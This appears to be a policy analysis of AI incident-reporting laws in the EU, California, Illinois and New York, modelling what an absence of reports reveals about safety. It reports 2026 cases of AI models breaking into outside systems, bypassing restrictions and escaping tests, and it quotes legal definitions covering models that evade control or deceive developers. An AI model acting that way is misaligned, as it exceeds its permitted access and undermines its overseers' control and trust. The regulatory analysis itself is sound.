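In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose using the existing filings instead. They want the SEC to specify which AI incidents are material, in a rule modeled on its 2023 rule on cyberattacks. Their examples include systematic model failures, errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers, major outages, and the loss of access to another company's model. The SEC, not companies, would then decide which incidents count. But outages and lost access mainly harm the business and its customers, a disinformation campaign might not qualify, and private developers would still not be covered.

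Disclosing harms in financial filings may still do some good. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in these filings. Those operators had to report specific violations and accidents, whereas most AI companies publish general warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues also propose that public authorities fine companies for harms to people who aren't their customers, so that those harms become financial risks that investors need to know about.

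No single remedy covers all five choices. An outside audit or random inspection addresses how hard the developer looks for incidents, while a separate record-keeper addresses the definition, the clock and the audience. The exposure figures are the easiest to fix, because developers already have them for billing and planning, and a total number of conversations or cases reveals nothing about any individual user. Without that total, outsiders can't check a developer's claim that it has had few incidents.

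## Do reporting laws make silence informative?

A law that requires developers to report harms can make an absence of reports much better evidence of safety, but the laws passed so far do this for very few kinds of harm. How much a law strengthens this evidence depends on who must report, which harms count, when the reporting period starts, what the authorities publish and who checks compliance.

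If the developer is the only one reporting, the reporting probability π is the product of three shares:

π = share of harms the developer learns about × share of those the law covers × share of covered harms it reports

A duty to report mainly affects the share of known harms that the developer reports. Suppose the developer in the running example learns about 20% of harms and, without a law, reports half of them, so π is the usual 10%. A law that covered every harm and was always obeyed would raise π to 20%. The expected number of reports by week 20 would double to 3.7, and the chance of having no reports by then would fall from 16% to 2.5%.

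But if the law covered only physical injuries, a fifth of all harms, and the developer reported nothing else, π would be 4% and the chance of an empty record would be 48%. Although this developer obeyed the law, its silence would be weaker evidence of safety than that of a developer that voluntarily reported half of the harms it knew about.

### The rules in Europe and three US states

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that reads medical scans or scores loan applicants. The US has no federal law that clearly requires such reports, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own reporting laws.

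The table draws on two statutes, *California SB 53* (2025), as copied by AGORA, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). For Article 73, it relies on Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
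| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| Which harms count | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | Same as Article 55 | Four narrow kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same as California |
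| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a possible death; 2 for widespread infringements or infrastructure disruption | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| Who sees the reports | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities | A state agency; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary | Two state bodies; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary |
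| Who checks | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate the model | National authorities | The Attorney General can seek penalties | Outside auditors check the developer's safety framework |

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident and, like Illinois' law, has a 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as following one template. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two will apply from 2027.

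Article 73 will take longer because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote its draft guidance on Article 73 for the earlier date.

The state laws apply only to companies that train very large models. A start-up that builds an assistant on another company's model has no duty to report, and the model's developer may never hear about harm the assistant causes.

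### How a legal count can stay at zero

Under the EU definition, a single death or serious injury is enough to make an event a serious incident, even if the AI system caused the harm indirectly. The draft guidance gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that leads to harm only after a doctor acts on it. The missed tumours described earlier could therefore count as serious incidents.

The state definition is far narrower. A critical safety incident must be one of the following:

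1. Someone steals, accesses or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control.
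3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A chatbot that encouraged a thousand people to harm themselves would probably not produce even one reportable incident, because the conversations would be separate events and none would involve a weapon, a crime by an unsupervised model or a model's escape.

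Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the running example's harms met the state definition. The assistant causes about 130 harms a year, so the chance of a year with no reportable incident is 99.9%. If the harm rate quadrupled, the chance would still be 99.5%. By Bayes' rule, an empty legal record would lower the odds of a quadrupled harm rate by only 0.4%.

An absence of reports is good evidence that no mass-casualty event has happened, but people would have heard about one even without a reporting law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes the same objection to laws that cover only massive damage or loss of life.

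Even under Europe's lower threshold, harm that builds up over many small interactions may never include an event serious enough to report. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft guidance for assuming that each incident involves one system failing on one occasion.

### A clock that starts at discovery

The fixed deadlines all start when the developer learns about the incident, except for some imminent dangers, where the developer must also recognise the danger. Suppose a model causes a reportable harm on 10 January, its developer discovers this on 10 July, and the report arrives on 25 July. California law allows this, although the report comes 196 days after the harm. Illinois' much stricter deadline would bring the report forward by only 12 days.

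None of these laws puts a time limit on discovery. To see how much this matters, suppose the 20-week average delay in the running example is the time until discovery, and the developer then uses every day the law allows:

| Average time to discovery | Time allowed for reporting | Expected reports by week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 15 days | 1.5 |
| 20 weeks | 72 hours | 1.8 |
| 10 weeks | 15 days | 2.4 |

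Halving the time it takes to discover a harm does more than cutting the reporting deadline by four-fifths. Faster discovery requires a duty to look for harms, but the laws impose only weak ones. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, which arguably includes searching for them. California requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying critical safety incidents, but sets no minimum for how hard they must look. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

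It also matters what starts the reporting clock. A company in California could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. In Illinois the clock starts when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't wait for the investigation to finish. After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI waited at least 29 days, while it investigated, before telling the Australian government. If a rule like Illinois' had covered the breach, it would have cut that wait to 3 days, but it wouldn't have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach.

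Neither state's list of required details includes the date of discovery. The agency will know when the incident happened and when the report arrived, so it can measure the total delay, but it can't tell from these dates whether the developer met the deadline. The state could easily add the discovery date to the form, and could then see whether slow detection or slow reporting caused the delay.

### What will the first official count show?

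People outside government have no state count of reports to interpret yet. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives the reports and must produce its first summary by 1 January 2027. The state's schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that date but no filed report. OES also has a portal for confidential submissions, but its page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no counts. Illinois has until 1 January 2029 to produce its first summary.

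If California's first summary reports zero incidents, that will be weak evidence that 2026 was a safe year. At least ten break-ins by AI models that year are publicly known, yet Fischer and Presta found that no such incident had clearly met the state definition. If the summary does report any incidents, readers still won't know which companies were responsible, because OES must anonymise and aggregate the information and the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests.

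The summary could also omit incidents that someone did report, because it covers only those OES has reviewed. OES must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those that members of the public submit through the portal.

SB 53 also does not require the figures needed to turn a count of reports into a rate. Developers must publish the languages a new model supports and its intended uses, but not how many people use it or how often.

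*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats SB 53 as a first step towards better evidence about AI risks, and concludes that California must still ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Confidential reports can help officials respond to a dangerous model, but people outside government cannot tell whether a company has filed ten reports or none.

### Were the 2026 break-ins serious incidents?

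The break-ins during AI tests in 2026 were the first major test of these laws, and lawyers disagree about whether developers had to report them.

Arnold and Llerena examined the Hugging Face attack under the state definition. The attack caused no physical injury and limited financial damage, so only the fourth category, deception, could apply. OpenAI's models had bypassed their restrictions and used stolen answers, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI. It would be even harder to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a full investigation to decide whether such an incident is reportable, even though reports are meant to prompt that investigation.

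One of the two questions in the EU dispute is whether a hack that causes no deaths, injuries or serious damage can be a serious incident. According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission's published guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding.

The other question is whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

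OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. On 29 August it sent its first formal information requests, which Mondaq describes as legally binding. The Commission didn't name the recipients.

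In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office had by then judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack insufficient.

Information requests normally come before formal proceedings, though some news reports call this an investigation. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

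The outcome will affect what outsiders can infer from silence. If the Commission's interpretation prevails, a developer that doesn't report a similar break-in to the AI Office risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual turnover. A developer's silence would then be some evidence that it knew of no such break-in. If the companies can successfully argue that the law doesn't apply, silence would show almost nothing about break-ins during tests.

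### Who would notice a missing report?

A legal duty to report leads a company to disclose more of the harms it knows about only if the company expects someone to notice missing reports. SB 53 requires OES to review the reports developers send, but not to look for missing ones. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If the chance of detection were 10%, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000 per violation. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so this penalty is a weak deterrent on its own.

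Employees may be a stronger check on whether developers report incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees who tell the authorities they believe a developer has failed to report a critical safety incident. But whistleblowers can't report harms that nobody at the company has noticed.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. This audit is the best check in the three state laws, but it covers the section on safety frameworks, not the section on incident reports. An auditor could test whether a developer follows its own plan for identifying incidents, but the audit clause doesn't require the auditor to search the logs for incidents the developer missed.

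The AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. But it has to suspect a problem first, and in the 2026 cases OpenAI and Anthropic came forward themselves.

### Mandatory, voluntary and confidential reporting

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They also found that proposals for reporting systems had different and sometimes conflicting goals. The goal matters because, as other industries show, a system that is good for learning how things go wrong can be poor for counting how often they do.

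Under mandatory reporting, silence is most informative when everyone can recognise a reportable event. California's rule on self-driving test cars works well in this respect because a company can hardly dispute whether its car hit something. Voluntary systems can collect reports of problems that no rule anticipated, but the studies of drug reactions found that most reactions are never reported. Confidential systems, like NASA's for pilots, encourage people to admit mistakes and near misses, but a month with few reports could mean safer flying or less trust in the system.

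Regulators can combine these designs, as the FDA does for medical devices. An AI regulator could require reports of a few clearly defined events and accept confidential reports of everything else. It should use only the mandatory reports to estimate rates.

"A model gained access to an outside organisation's computer system without permission" would be a clear trigger for a report. It would have covered all ten break-ins, without anyone having to decide whether a model was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected events. Those reports would be very useful for learning about the risks, but a company's silence would be hard to interpret because outsiders can't check what the company expected.

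### The case against wider duties

The most obvious objection to wider duties is that they would produce too many reports. That wouldn't happen in the running example, where a developer that learned of 20% of its 130 harms a year would file 26 reports. But ChatGPT has so many users that if OpenAI had to report every conversation that might have involved harm, no agency could read them all, and reports of serious events could go unread among thousands of trivial ones.

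A regulator can avoid this by asking for totals instead of individual reports on common harms. Every three months, a developer could submit the number of conversations its classifier flagged, the share that human readers confirmed in a random sample, and the total number of conversations. These figures would be more useful for measurement than a million separate reports because they show how many conversations the harms came from. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for many events, partly because they let companies fix urgent problems first.

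Companies also complain about the cost of reporting, particularly in the first days after an incident, when they know least. But state laws currently require reports to include only a few basic facts and a short description, and Article 73 lets companies file an incomplete report and add to it later. A broad duty to send a short notice would probably cost less than a narrow duty that requires lawyers to analyse four disputed definitions.

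Defensive classification is a more serious problem. A company can avoid reporting a harm by calling it a quality problem or a user error, and vague rules make this easier. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the EU definition because many of its terms are undefined or unclear. One company might report every doubtful case to be safe while another reports none, and their counts would then depend more on how cautious their lawyers are than on how safe their products are.

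A wide duty to report can also discourage companies from searching for harms. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky. Its template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may help in court, but it won't stop customers from leaving. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't escape the duty to report by looking less carefully. The same reasoning supports a minimum standard for searching logs.

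Narrow definitions don't prevent defensive classification either, as the argument over "deceptive techniques" shows. The better remedy is to have auditors check a random sample of the cases a company decided not to report. If a company made 2,000 such decisions in a year, and an auditor found that 10 of a random 200 were wrong, an analyst could estimate that about 100 reports were missing and add them to the count.
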